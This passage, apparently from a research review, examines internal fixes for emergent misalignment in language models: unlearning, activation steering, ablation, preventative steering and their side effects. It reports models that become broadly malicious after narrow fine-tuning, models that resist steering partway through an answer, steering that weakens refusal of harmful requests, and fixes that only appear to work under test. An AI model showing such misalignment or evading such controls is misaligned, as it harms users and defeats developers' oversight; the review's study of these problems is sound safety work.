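RMU changes activations, as many internal fixes do, but the model relearned the removed knowledge seven times faster than a model that had never had it could learn it. Knowledge that was confined to part of the network during training and then removed took as long to relearn as knowledge the model had never had, which is about as durable as removal can be. But *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out that such methods require training from scratch and don't apply to a model that has already spread the knowledge across its weights. The same paper cites a 2024 finding that even fine-tuning on unrelated data can restore knowledge removed by unlearning.

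These results may not hold as well for character traits. A model that has truly lost a phone number needs to see it again to relearn it, whereas a model that has lost a malicious disposition may be able to rebuild it from what it read about malicious people throughout pretraining.

### Can a model recover from steering?

Steering a model as it runs can stop working even while the steering is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model sometimes overcomes the steering partway through an answer. They asked five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families to explain 38 everyday topics, while steering every generated token with a latent unrelated to the question. They set the steering strength so that first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

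In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while researchers steered it toward body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and started again with a much better explanation. Such successful restarts occurred in 3.8% of its 4,877 answers, and in under 1% of the other models' answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of the five models, but the experiment can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training.

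The model probably detects the problem from its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the opening of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7.0 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

Reading its own text doesn't fully explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under continued steering, answers scored 8.7 for relevance without a preceding passage of on-topic text and 30.4 with one. Text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5, so a relevant passage accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the correction's wording or from some internal resistance to the steering.

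A recovery rate of 3.8% is a small problem for a fix, but it rose to 14.8% when the researchers prompted Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Developers often give deployed models similar instructions.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to removing a harmful trait. Steering toward body positions produces an obvious mistake for the model to correct, whereas steering away from malice should produce a sensible answer. A misaligned model might still treat a helpful answer as a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues list safety-relevant steering as an open question.

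*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal online post, argues that the problem will grow as models improve. Steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but weak enough that the model remains capable. If better models can recover from stronger steering but are no better at staying capable under it, the range of useful strengths will shrink and may disappear.

The post tests this on the Gemma 3 models by asking what kind of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering toward "owl". The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two further questions, tested only on the three smaller models, showed a similar pattern. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier research in which a common steering method also became less effective in larger models.

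This is thin evidence against internal fixes. The test used a very simple vector to make the model state something it knew to be false, and the post suggests that larger models may store facts more redundantly, which would make that task unusually hard. Replies to the post suggest steering at more layers or using better vectors. Subtracting the toxic persona latent also worked on GPT-4o, so steering against a harmful trait doesn't fail in every large model. Developers who plan to rely on steering for years still have reason for concern, because nobody has measured how well it suppresses a harmful disposition across successive generations of models.

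### Contexts and re-injection

Some misalignment appears only when a prompt contains a cue from the training data. Researchers have checked for this conditional misalignment much more thoroughly after retraining than after internal fixes. The best evidence for an internal fix is indirect. Nadaf's ablated model behaved well even on the topic of the harmful training data, where conditional misalignment would be most likely to appear, though the model may have learned too little for a cue to trigger anything. Preventative steering also protected better when Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt, but a prompt that resembles the training conditions would be a harder test.

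The re-injection results cover only one fix, a weight edit that failed to raise the dose needed to bring back the persona. The test would be just as easy to run on a retrained model. If a model repaired with good examples became misaligned at a lower dose than the original healthy model, that would suggest part of the disposition had survived, even if all its ordinary answers were good.

### Moving a fix to a later model

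Although a trait direction is specific to one model, it may remain usable after some further training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment with an honesty vector from the aligned Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with the original vector reduced misalignment and raised honesty above the original model's level, although the average alignment score recovered only partially.

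The experiment strengthened a good trait instead of removing a bad one, and covered only one fine-tune. Reusing a direction can also fail, as when Drake and Eberstadt failed to repair a medical model with a direction from an insecure-code model. For an entirely new model, a developer would have to extract the direction again. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did this for each of their three models, using a different autoencoder each time.

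Retraining has a practical advantage here because its examples are text, so a developer can use them with any model without first locating a trait direction. The examples may not work equally well on every model.

### The fixes compared

The table lists the results for each fix. Blank cells mark tests that none of these studies ran. The results can't be ranked because the models, data and strictness of the tests differ.

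| Fix | More training | Unfamiliar contexts | Re-injection | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or ablation as the model runs | | Mixed on summaries and emails (writing styles only) | | Mixed: an honesty vector survived one harmful fine-tune, but a code direction failed on a medical model |
| Weight edit | | Inconclusive | No higher dose needed, but a weak test | |
| Preventative steering | | Better protection with a changed system prompt | | |
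| Penalty on latents | About 32% misaligned after two passes | | | |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 0.024% misaligned after two passes, but narrow task lost | No reckless answers on the training topic | | |
| Corrective fine-tuning | Harmful data misaligned the models again | 0.41% misaligned with a coding cue | | |
| Dilution | | Up to 31.2% misaligned with a coding cue | | |
| Inoculation | | 0.3 to 7.1% misaligned with a classroom cue | | |

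## What else changes when a trait direction is altered?

Altering a trait direction can have side effects even when the diagnosis is correct. The direction for a harmful trait usually overlaps with the directions for other behaviors, so moving the activations along one also moves them along the others. Some side effects affect what the model was supposed to learn, such as the new facts that subtraction suppressed and the narrow task that ablation removed. Others affect behavior the developer never meant to change, such as refusing dangerous requests.

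### Why directions overlap

A residual stream with 5,120 dimensions can have at most 5,120 mutually perpendicular directions, but language models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. For instance, the autoencoder in the BLOCK-EM experiments used about 131,000 latents to describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Most pairs of concepts must therefore have directions that partly overlap, which researchers call superposition.

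This crowding alone could produce mostly small overlaps, since two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Larger overlaps probably arise because two traits tend to occur together, or because the researcher's examples of one trait also show the other.

Suppose sycophancy lies along v = (1, 0) and warmth along w = (0.5, 0.87). Both vectors have length one, and their cosine is v·w = 0.5. The table shows how the activation h = (3, 4) changes when a developer tries to remove the sycophancy.

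| Operation | New activation | Component along sycophancy | Component along warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 3 | 4.96 |
| Subtraction, α = 2 | (1, 4) | 1 | 3.96 |
| Ablation | (0, 4) | 0 | 3.46 |
| Subtraction of the part of v perpendicular to w, α = 2 | (1.27, 5) | 1.27 | 4.96 |

Subtraction lowers the warmth component by α(v·w), which is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Ablation lowers it by (v·h)(v·w), or 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

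The last row uses a common remedy called orthogonalization. Before steering, the developer removes the overlap from the sycophancy direction, v − (v·w)w, and rescales the result to length one. Warmth then stays the same, but the push against sycophancy falls from 2 to 1.73. The loss grows with the overlap. At a cosine of 0.84, the push would be only 54% as strong as without orthogonalization, so the developer would have to steer almost twice as hard for the same effect.

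These are changes in activations, which may not produce equal changes in behavior. *PERSONA* (2026) tested directions for nervousness and carelessness, which had a correlation of 0.60. Steering toward nervousness also made the model more careless, but the effect on carelessness was only 18% as large as the effect on nervousness. The correlation correctly predicted that carelessness would increase but would have been a poor guide to the size of the increase.

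### Sycophancy and openness to evidence

A fix for sycophancy could easily make a model stubborn. The fix should stop the model from giving up a correct answer just because the user objects, but it may also stop the model from giving up a wrong answer when the user produces evidence, since both involve changing an answer after feedback.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters yielded to unsupported pressure and how often they corrected themselves in response to evidence. In the first test, the user suggested a wrong answer without giving a reason after the model had answered correctly. In the second, the model received a note containing evidence for the right answer after it had answered incorrectly. Before any fix, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 70.5% of the time and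 corrected itself 60.7% of the time, averaged over four datasets.

The main fix they tested was retraining each model to prefer answers that held firm under pressure. This reduced yielding on all four datasets in three of the models. In each of those three, it also reduced updating on three of the datasets, according to at least one of two measures. Some of these losses were small, but in the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, yielding fell by 33 points and updating fell by 49 to 54. Training on both goals together reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it in any model. Retraining can therefore have this kind of side effect too, so a fair comparison between retraining and altering trait directions has to measure it for both.

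Ma and colleagues also computed a direction for each behavior and found cosines of 0.40 to 0.84 between the two, depending on the model and dataset. The true overlap may be lower because they compared activations after feedback with activations without feedback, so both directions include whatever changes when a user sends a second message. Using a neutral second message as the baseline would remove that shared part.

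Orthogonalizing the two directions helped modestly. On one dataset, 10 of 36 steering settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. With so many settings and such small changes, some of these successes could be due to chance.

Warmth is also hard to separate from sycophancy. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), researchers wrote examples intended to show only one of the two, but the activations still contained almost no cases that were warm without being sycophantic. Orthogonalization made the separation clearer but couldn't supply the missing cases. A developer might do better to write examples of friendly disagreement and extract the directions again.

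### Can a developer predict side effects from the overlap?

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested whether a developer could predict side effects from the overlap between trait directions, measured by their cosines. They studied 67 behaviors, such as being concise, showing initiative and disclosing uncertainty. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B toward or away from one behavior at a time, and a judge model scored the answers for all 67 from 1 to 4.

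Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

Ordinary cosine similarity between trait directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained only 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is the same in either order, while side effects often depend on which trait is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

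The overlap also depends on the layer at which the developer measures it. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same two attributes can have nearly perpendicular directions at one layer and strongly opposed ones at another. Changing the layer therefore changes the side effects but doesn't guarantee fewer of them.

Ong and colleagues developed a better forecast that requires no steering. They first trained a linear probe rⱼ for each behavior j, which estimates the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. They then fitted a matrix W that predicts activations at the later layer from those at the steered layer. For a steering direction vᵢ, the forecast effect on behavior j is

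(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

This forecast uses a direction for the steered behavior and a probe for the affected behavior, so it can differ when the two behaviors swap roles. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, it got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at ranking behaviors by how strongly they would change. The forecast could help a developer decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

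A single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation in the side effects. Checking whether a fix has made answers longer, shorter or less detailed is therefore an easy first test. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed this pattern from the data, so other tests are also needed.

### An audit of preventative steering

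Preventative steering looked safe in early tests because it largely preserved MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues checked whether the three models they had steered while fine-tuning on hallucination or sycophancy data still refused harmful requests.

The table compares fine-tuning without steering to fine-tuning with steering at strength 3 on three safety benchmarks. HarmBench measures the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, called the attack success rate. StrongREJECT scores how far a model assists with forbidden requests. The XSTest figures here give the share of unsafe prompts with which the model complied. Lower is safer on all three.

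| Model | HarmBench, hallucination | HarmBench, sycophancy | XSTest, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 20% → 14% | Slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above in all three models. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. A developer who measured only hallucination would have concluded that steering at these strengths did almost nothing.

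The pattern had exceptions. In Llama, HarmBench attack success was lowest, at 14.5%, at strength 2.25 and rose at higher strengths. On XSTest, compliance with unsafe prompts leveled off at about 25 to 30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37 to 43% in the larger one, while rates on the other two benchmarks approached zero.

The effects for sycophancy were smaller and varied by benchmark, so running only one could have misled a developer. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench score did not change, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement, and the XSTest score became markedly worse.

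None of these changes would have shown up on knowledge tests. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly.

Much of the benefit in the hallucination result may come from repairing damage done by the fine-tuning data. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B carried out 72% of the HarmBench requests after training on hallucination data, compared with 20% after training on sycophancy data. The other two models showed the same gap. Perhaps training a model to invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance also teaches it to answer requests that it should refuse. If the hallucination vector includes this general tendency to answer, adding the vector during training would leave less of that tendency for the weights to learn.

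To test this, a developer would need each model's benchmark scores from before any fine-tuning, which Tang and colleagues do not report. If the steered model complied with unsafe requests about as often as it originally did, steering would mostly have prevented the damage. If it complied far less often, it might now refuse harmless requests too, which the audit could not detect because it measured compliance only on unsafe ones.

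Each result in the audit comes from one training run without confidence intervals, so the smaller shifts for sycophancy could be noise. No condition used a random vector, so it is unclear whether the change in refusal is specific to the hallucination direction. Tang and colleagues also tested subtraction at inference, but only on the original models and without the safety benchmarks. It pushed both traits below 6% in all three models, though coherence in Llama fell to 40% at the highest strength used against hallucination. These tests don't establish which method is better for a model that has already learned the trait, or whether subtraction affects refusal in the same way.

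### Which behaviors change most?

Researchers were concerned about the side effects of steering before persona vectors were introduced. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with 29 latents related to social bias and political views. The model's general knowledge held up reasonably well at steering factors between −5 and 5 but fell sharply beyond that range.

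Even within that range, from −5 to 5, some latents affected unexpected topics. A latent for discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% but the age bias score by 13%. A latent for opposition to abortion increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points, while a latent specifically about immigration changed it by only about 4. The researchers had chosen the latents by reading texts that activated them, and concluded that such texts don't reliably show what steering a latent will do.

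In one study, steering two latents, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested. Off-target effects therefore aren't always harmful. The study covered only a few of the model's millions of latents and relied on multiple-choice questions. In a limited comparison, changing the prompt was about as likely to affect unrelated topics as steering was, which is another reason not to assume that only internal fixes have off-target effects.

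Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, carried out a broader comparison. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the results on 17 datasets covering seven areas, including bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behavior. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

√(average of (steered score − original score)²)

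where the average covers every dataset outside the area that the researchers meant to change. Squaring keeps gains from canceling losses. If three scores change by +6, −6 and 0 points, their average change is zero but their entanglement is 4.9. The measure therefore counts improvements as side effects too, and a developer has to look at the separate scores to see whether the model became better or worse.

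Social behaviors, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, changed most, along with moral and political judgments. Entanglement in the most affected area was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models, but it was always below 2% for reasoning. Similarly, in the audit of preventative steering, MMLU scores barely changed while refusal changed greatly. Developers often check that a fix has done no harm by using reasoning and knowledge tests, which seem to be among the tests least likely to detect a problem.

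The direction of a side effect could also differ between models. Steering to reduce answers that contradicted the supplied text made Gemma choose left-leaning political statements more often and Llama choose right-leaning ones more often. A developer can't assume that a side effect measured in one model will appear in another.

Siu and colleagues tried two ways of limiting side effects. One was to reject any direction that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled. The other was conditional steering, which steers only when the prompt's activations cross a threshold meant to detect the problem. Compared with steering every prompt without the check, it reduced entanglement while largely preserving the intended effect. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the test questions resembled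 the ordinary instructions that the researchers had used to set the threshold, which made the two hard to separate.

Conditional steering would suit a harmful disposition that appears in recognizable contexts. It is less promising for emergent misalignment, which can appear in answers to ordinary questions about boredom or money.

### What to measure before and after a fix

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. A fix has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. It has control specificity if it preserves behaviors close to the target, such as updating on evidence after a fix for sycophancy. It has robust specificity if it still preserves those nearby behaviors when the prompts are unfamiliar or adversarial. Of the twelve steering methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight included tests of fluency or general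 ability, two of nearby behavior, and none of robustness.

Several studies have found that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken refusal of harmful requests, sometimes in ways that standard tests miss. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that developers can remove much of this side effect while keeping the intended effect, so it needn't be a reason to abandon internal fixes.

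A low cosine between a steering direction and the model's refusal direction does not rule out a loss of safety. Some earlier research found that this cosine predicted the loss, but Ong and colleagues found no positive relationship between the cosine and the measured effect on refusal.

Before applying a fix, a developer would need:

- Scores for both the misaligned model and the model from before the harmful training, on every test that will follow the fix. Without the earlier model's scores, the developer can't distinguish a side effect from a recovery.
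- A list of behaviors close to the trait. For hallucination, it might include admitting ignorance and making reasonable guesses, and for malice, writing convincing villains.
- A forecast of which other behaviors are likely to change, to help decide where to spend the most test questions.

After the fix, the developer would need:

- Trait scores and side effects at several strengths, because refusal can change well before the trait does.
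- At least two or three measures of refusal, including one that uses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the others.
- Tests of the nearby behaviors on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, including the tasks that the model will perform in use.
- Scores for a random direction of the same length, and repeated training runs if the fix involves training.
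- The same scores for a model that retraining has brought to the same level of the trait.

These tests require many answers. For each direction, Ong and colleagues collected 20 answers to each of 96 prompts, and could detect effects of about 0.10 to 0.12 points on their 1-to-4 scale. A developer who asks a few dozen questions once each would miss most side effects of the size they typically found.

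## What does an internal fix cost when the diagnosis is wrong?

A correct diagnosis can justify some side effects. With a wrong one, the developer gets the side effects and keeps the misbehavior. Four different errors can lead to that result:

- The direction comes from another model or another kind of misbehavior, and this model doesn't depend on it.
- The direction is right but the operation is wrong, such as subtracting the direction when adding it would have helped.
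- No stable trait causes the behavior, so no trait direction is worth removing.
- The fix changes how the model behaves under test but not how it behaves elsewhere.

### A direction from the wrong model

The clearest example is Drake and Eberstadt's medical model. Ablating the model's own persona direction more than halved its misalignment, but ablating a persona direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not remove the misalignment. A developer who had only the code direction could easily have concluded that no persona was involved.

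Some geometry helps to explain the failure. Suppose that harmful training has shifted a model's activations by an amount s along a direction u, and that the developer ablates a different direction v. The shift that remains along u is

s(1 − (u·v)²)

If the cosine u·v is 0.8, ablation leaves 36% of the shift. At 0.57 it leaves 68%, and at 0.27 it leaves 93%. The 0.27 is Drake and Eberstadt's corrected cosine between the code and medical personas, the closest pair of the four they compared. Ablation acts on the uncorrected activations, where overlaps are usually larger, so the 93% is only an illustration.

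These small cosines don't seem to come from noisy measurement. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the training on insecure code with new random seeds, the resulting directions had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another. The overlap between code and medicine stayed between 0.18 and 0.30 whichever code run they used. The training method probably doesn't explain them either. The code direction came from LoRA and the other three from full fine-tuning, yet the largest overlap was between code and medicine.

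Uncorrected cosines are much higher. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports values of 0.65 to 0.81 among models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice, which could lead a developer to expect one direction to repair all three. The failed ablation suggests that corrected values are a better guide to whether a direction will work across models, though this is a single case.

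A borrowed direction can work when it comes from the same model before it became misaligned. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues extracted personality vectors from an instruction-tuned model and used them to control misalignment in harmfully fine-tuned versions of it. They found that the geometry of personality traits was highly stable across the original and misaligned versions. Nadaf also used directions from before the model became misaligned, and ablating them removed about a third of the misalignment.

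### The right direction with the wrong operation

In the same experiments by Aneja and colleagues, ablating the "evil" persona vector raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying it brought misalignment below 3%. A developer who ablated the vector to improve the model would have made it much worse.

Ablating an evil direction may make a healthy model worse because the model's component along that direction can be negative, so removing it pushes the model toward evil, as already seen with concept ablation fine-tuning. In Nadaf's model, ablating the persona directions reduced misalignment, so a developer can't assume either result. Measuring the average component in both the healthy and misaligned models before intervening would show which way ablation will push.

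Subtracting a persona direction after training usually helps, but subtracting it throughout fine-tuning on bad medical advice roughly doubled the resulting misalignment.

A developer can also go wrong by steering along the direction that best detects a problem. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a direction can predict a concept well because it picks up variation that merely accompanies the concept. Changing that variation may not change the behavior.

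In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe trained on the model's activations could detect a type of failure on medical questions that steering did not correct. The probe's confidence about a question did not correlate with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). About 88% of the signal that separated failures from successes was shared with computation the model needed for the task, and erasing that signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

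A direction can be a good target for steering even when the answer can't be read from the model's activations, and this mismatch may be more common than the reverse. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 combinations of task and model. The steering vectors make a model perform a task, and the answer is read by treating intermediate activations as if they were the final output. Steering worked in ten combinations where the answer was not readable, and failed in three where it was readable. In one model, a vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital city 88% of the time, while the answer was readable at most 5.6% of the time.

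Some internal measurements predict where steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well a concept's representation lines up with the model's output. This measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, across 24 concept families in each of five models. These were simple two-way concepts, so the measure may not work as well for a disposition such as malice.

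### What if no stable trait is responsible?

Most internal fixes for emergent misalignment are based on the idea that harmful training strengthens a persona, but researchers still disagree about whether it does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it an open question why narrow data generalizes so broadly, partly because researchers have tested their explanations on different models and training setups. Three rival diagnoses imply different fixes.

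#### Overtraining

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue that the misalignment comes from training that continues after the model has learned the task. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model counted as emergently misaligned only if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard in both training runs.

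Seven runs across five models produced misalignment. For each, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly worse. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, and at least 90% of it in five of the seven runs. The fix is to stop training earlier. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o with a much lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task.

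The diagnosis works less well for openly harmful data. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, on average when they had learned only 39% of the task, and no model could keep 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. A result of "not significantly worse" also doesn't rule out a small amount of misalignment that the test missed.

Overtraining and a strengthened persona may be compatible explanations. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code raised the misalignment margin more than a first step on the same code presented as educational. The effect of that step also predicted how the margin moved over the next 375 steps. The shift might therefore begin immediately and become visible in the model's answers only later. In that case, early stopping would work by halting the persona's growth before it affected behavior.

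#### Collapse of the model's personas

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. They asked models from four families to play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o's characters became cruder after training on code. The share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code.

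They had also become less consistent. A measure of how reliably the same character repeats an answer fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning on any code. A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain the rest. MMLU accuracy did not detectably fall in any model family, and all three versions of GPT-4o answered 300 out of 300 questions correctly in a simple lookup task with the same response format.

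Costa and Vicente also gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 character prompts and measured how many directions the resulting activations effectively varied along. Their measure is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the variance along one direction. Equal variance along four directions gives 4, while variance along only one gives 1. The number was lower in the insecure version than in the original or the secure version, most clearly in the final layers.

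Costa and Vicente also report in an earlier abstract that the insecure models, when given no character to play, answered differently from original models playing toxic characters. This counts against the idea that harmful training only switches the model to a villain. However, differences between characters increased much less with bad medical, financial and sports advice (4 to 16%) than with insecure code (37 to 112%), although the advice runs also used a lower learning rate.

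If the diagnosis is right, subtracting a villain direction would not restore the lost distinctions between characters. The developer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint or, perhaps, train the model to play varied characters consistently. Nobody appears to have tested that remedy. Costa and Vicente say the collapse can accompany a shift toward a darker persona, so targeting a trait direction could still help with part of the problem.

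#### General erosion of alignment

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), narrow fine-tuning wears away the internal structure that makes a model aligned. If so, the natural fix is to repeat some of the alignment training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this account in their own data. The models that started out best aligned lost the most alignment (r = −0.60), though they acknowledge that those models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning.

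Drake and Eberstadt tested whether misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B came from eroded alignment or a strengthened persona. They computed an alignment axis from the difference between the instruction-tuned model and its base model, then measured how far fine-tuning moved the instruction-tuned model back along it. Training on insecure code and training on secure code moved the model about equally, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Only the model trained on insecure code with LoRA was misaligned, and only that model had moved toward the persona.

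So in this model family, erosion of this kind is not enough to cause broad misalignment. However, the alignment axis is a crude measure. It includes everything instruction tuning changed, such as chat style, and the fine-tuning used plain text without a chat format. The test could have missed erosion of a narrower safety mechanism.

#### Telling the diagnoses apart

The table gives the fix that each diagnosis implies and a result that would support it.

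| Diagnosis | Implied fix | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened persona | Subtract, ablate or block the direction | Removing the direction reduces misbehavior, but removing a random one doesn't |
| Overtraining | Stop earlier or lower the learning rate | Checkpoints show that the model learned the task before it misbehaved |
| Collapse of personas | Return to an earlier checkpoint or train on varied characters | Role-played answers become more extreme and less consistent than after harmless training |
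| General erosion | Repeat alignment training | Harmless fine-tuning moves the model as far and causes similar misbehavior |

The model may also be less misaligned than its score suggests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites research in which the usual measure shifted substantially when the same answers were scored with a different judge or threshold. The measure also failed to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability, which removing a trait direction can't reverse.

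An advantage of corrective fine-tuning is that developers can use it without choosing between these diagnoses. It could plausibly work by weakening a persona or by reversing erosion, so developers would learn little from its success about which diagnosis is right.

### A fix that works only under test

Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models looked aligned on the 240 sentence openings, so the researchers also tested them with adversarial prompts. On these prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a version trained on secure code. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned model, so early stopping had only appeared to fix it.

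A change in test format can also look like an improvement. One of Drake and Eberstadt's models gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in the plain-text format used for its training but 2.1% of the time in its ordinary chat format. A developer who diagnosed this model in plain text, applied a useless fix and then tested it in chat would have seen the rate of misaligned answers fall by more than half.

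Both examples are more about the test than the direction, so a developer who has found the right direction can still make this mistake. Corrective fine-tuning and inoculation have the same problem, as the tests for conditional misalignment showed.

### Does a successful fix confirm the diagnosis?

Research on editing facts gives reasons to doubt that a successful fix confirms the diagnosis. Editing a location may change a behavior even if the behavior doesn't depend on that location.

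Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. In one example, GPT-J completes a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The method has three steps:

- Add random noise to the tokens that name the Space Needle, which lowers the probability of "Seattle" to 0.001.
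- Copy the activations from a few neighboring layers of the undisturbed run into the noisy run.
- Measure how much of the original probability returns. The layers that restore the most seem to carry the fact.

They then edited each fact at various layers to make the model give a false answer. Edits generally worked no better at the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was nearly as unhelpful for erasing facts, which is closer to removing a trait than making the model give a false answer is.

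Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model has accumulated at others. Their results cover short factual prompts and fairly small models, and later work also limits the conclusion. Guo and colleagues confirmed that this kind of tracing is a poor guide to editing, but found that edits to the layers that look up facts lasted longer than edits elsewhere.

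Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model in which earlier researchers had picked 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up each attention block) because probes could detect truthfulness from them. Steering those heads made the model more truthful, while steering 16 random heads usually did little. By the usual standard, this was strong evidence that truthfulness depended on the chosen heads.

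Wang and Veitch then searched for the best edit at each location by training a small weight change on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. The best edits to random heads often worked as well as the best edits to the chosen heads, and nearly as well as fine-tuning that wasn't limited to specific heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, there were five where editing that head alone achieved the full effect, and probes did poorly at detecting truthfulness from all five.

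This weakens the random controls used to test internal fixes. Those controls can show that changing a trait direction has an effect that an arbitrary change lacks, but a well-chosen edit elsewhere might work just as well. Ablation is still better evidence than the edits Wang and Veitch tested, because it can only remove a component, while those edits could teach the model new behavior.

A fix can therefore work even when the diagnosis is wrong. The mistake may do no harm at first, but it causes problems later if the developer relies on the diagnosis to choose which contexts to test or which signal to monitor.

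### Lost time, damaged abilities and a blind monitor

Internal fixes often require work that is wasted if the diagnosis is wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that concept ablation fine-tuning requires people to interpret directions separately for each model, whereas early stopping only requires testing saved checkpoints. While the developer pursues a wrong diagnosis, the misaligned model remains either in use or unavailable.

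An internal fix can damage other abilities even when the diagnosis is wrong. In the medical experiment, erasing the concept lowered accuracy, even though steering along it had corrected nothing. Altering a trait direction can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

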